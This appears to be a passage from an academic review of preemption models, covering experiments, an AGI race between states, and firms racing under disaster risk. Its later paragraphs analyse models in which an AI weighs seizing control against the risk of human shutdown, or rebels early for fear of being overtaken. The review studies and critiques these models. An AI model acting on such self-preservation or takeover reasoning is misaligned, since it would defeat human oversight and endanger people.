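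*Fight or Flight* (Van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, 2022) offers some experimental evidence on when people rush to fight. Pairs of players could wait, flee or start a fight, which the stronger player would win. When beating a rival paid more than letting the rival escape, players soon learned to act in a split second. When letting the rival escape paid more, they tended to wait much longer, as the theory predicts, but a sizable minority still fought early after plenty of practice. Starting the fight did not improve a player's odds of winning it, so players rushed for fear of losing an opportunity. The experiment doesn't test the fear of surprise attack.

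### Models of preemption involving AI

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader gets a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

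L = πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in L and F, so it drops out when we set them equal. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. With π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 1,000, this threshold is V = 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above V = 262.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At V = 100, for example, leading is worth −130 and following −200.

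The comparison assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy. Tan defends this by treating the rival's acceleration as a given once the race is under way. But if both held back at V = 100, neither would suffer the −130. A state should deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 65 per cent chance that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If D were 2,000, that chance would have to exceed 82.5 per cent, so a larger catastrophe does deter a state that is unsure of its rival. Much of the contrast Tan draws between the AI race and nuclear deterrence, where D raises the threshold for attack, comes from assuming that a nuclear rival would stay peaceful and an AI rival would not.

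D also matters again if the states disagree about whose AI is safer. If each thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, leading appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. With D = 1,000, this reduction is worth 50, enough to make each want to lead even if the prize is worth nothing. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to lead. If the follower received 45 per cent of it, and the two AIs were equally safe, the prize value above which leading beats following would rise from 12.5 to 125.

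In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of a shared disaster restrains the race because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too. In one example, developing the technology further raises a firm's profits at a rate of 80 per cent a year when the two firms are level. The risk of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a rate of 40 per cent. If the firms can see each other stop, both stop within about 3.5 years. If the risk instead starts at 40 per cent, they stop within 1.7 years.

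Slow detection weakens this restraint, because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. With faster detection the race always ends, but each firm wants the other to stop first. The resulting war of attrition pushes the technology past the earlier limit by an amount that shrinks proportionally as the average detection delay falls.

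In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an AI that has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down by humans in each period. The AI earns 1 per period while it runs and values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. Cooperating is worth about 50 to it. Seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in doing so, so it prefers to seize control if that loss is below about 49. Saklakov argues that humans who foresee this will shut the AI down first, so no peaceful equilibrium exists.

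The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt itself carried no penalty. The assumption that the chance of shutdown is fixed matters more. If humans who trusted the AI never shut it down, cooperating would be worth 100 and the AI would have no reason to seize control. Peace and conflict could then both be equilibria, as in Schelling's game.

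According to a related argument, an AI that expects a more powerful AI to overtake it would rebel early. Suppose its chance of taking over is 10 per cent now and would be 40 per cent in a year, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a stronger AI with different goals will have made a takeover impossible by then. Waiting gives it only an 8 per cent chance, so it acts now. It would probably fail, which would alert humans to the danger. The argument applies only to an AI that cares about almost nothing except taking over. If cooperating with humans gave it even 15 per cent of what it would gain from a takeover, it would do better to cooperate than to gamble on a 10 per cent chance. It would also have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its goals.

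An AI that acts because it expects to be overtaken has a preventive motive, and much of what people call preemption in this field is also preventive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, but the other states would mainly fear a permanent loss of power. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to humans and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly equal power. If the AI systems' power keeps growing, they cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain made today, so humans may have a reason to fight while they are still strong. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities, which addresses the shift in power rather than the fear of a surprise attack.
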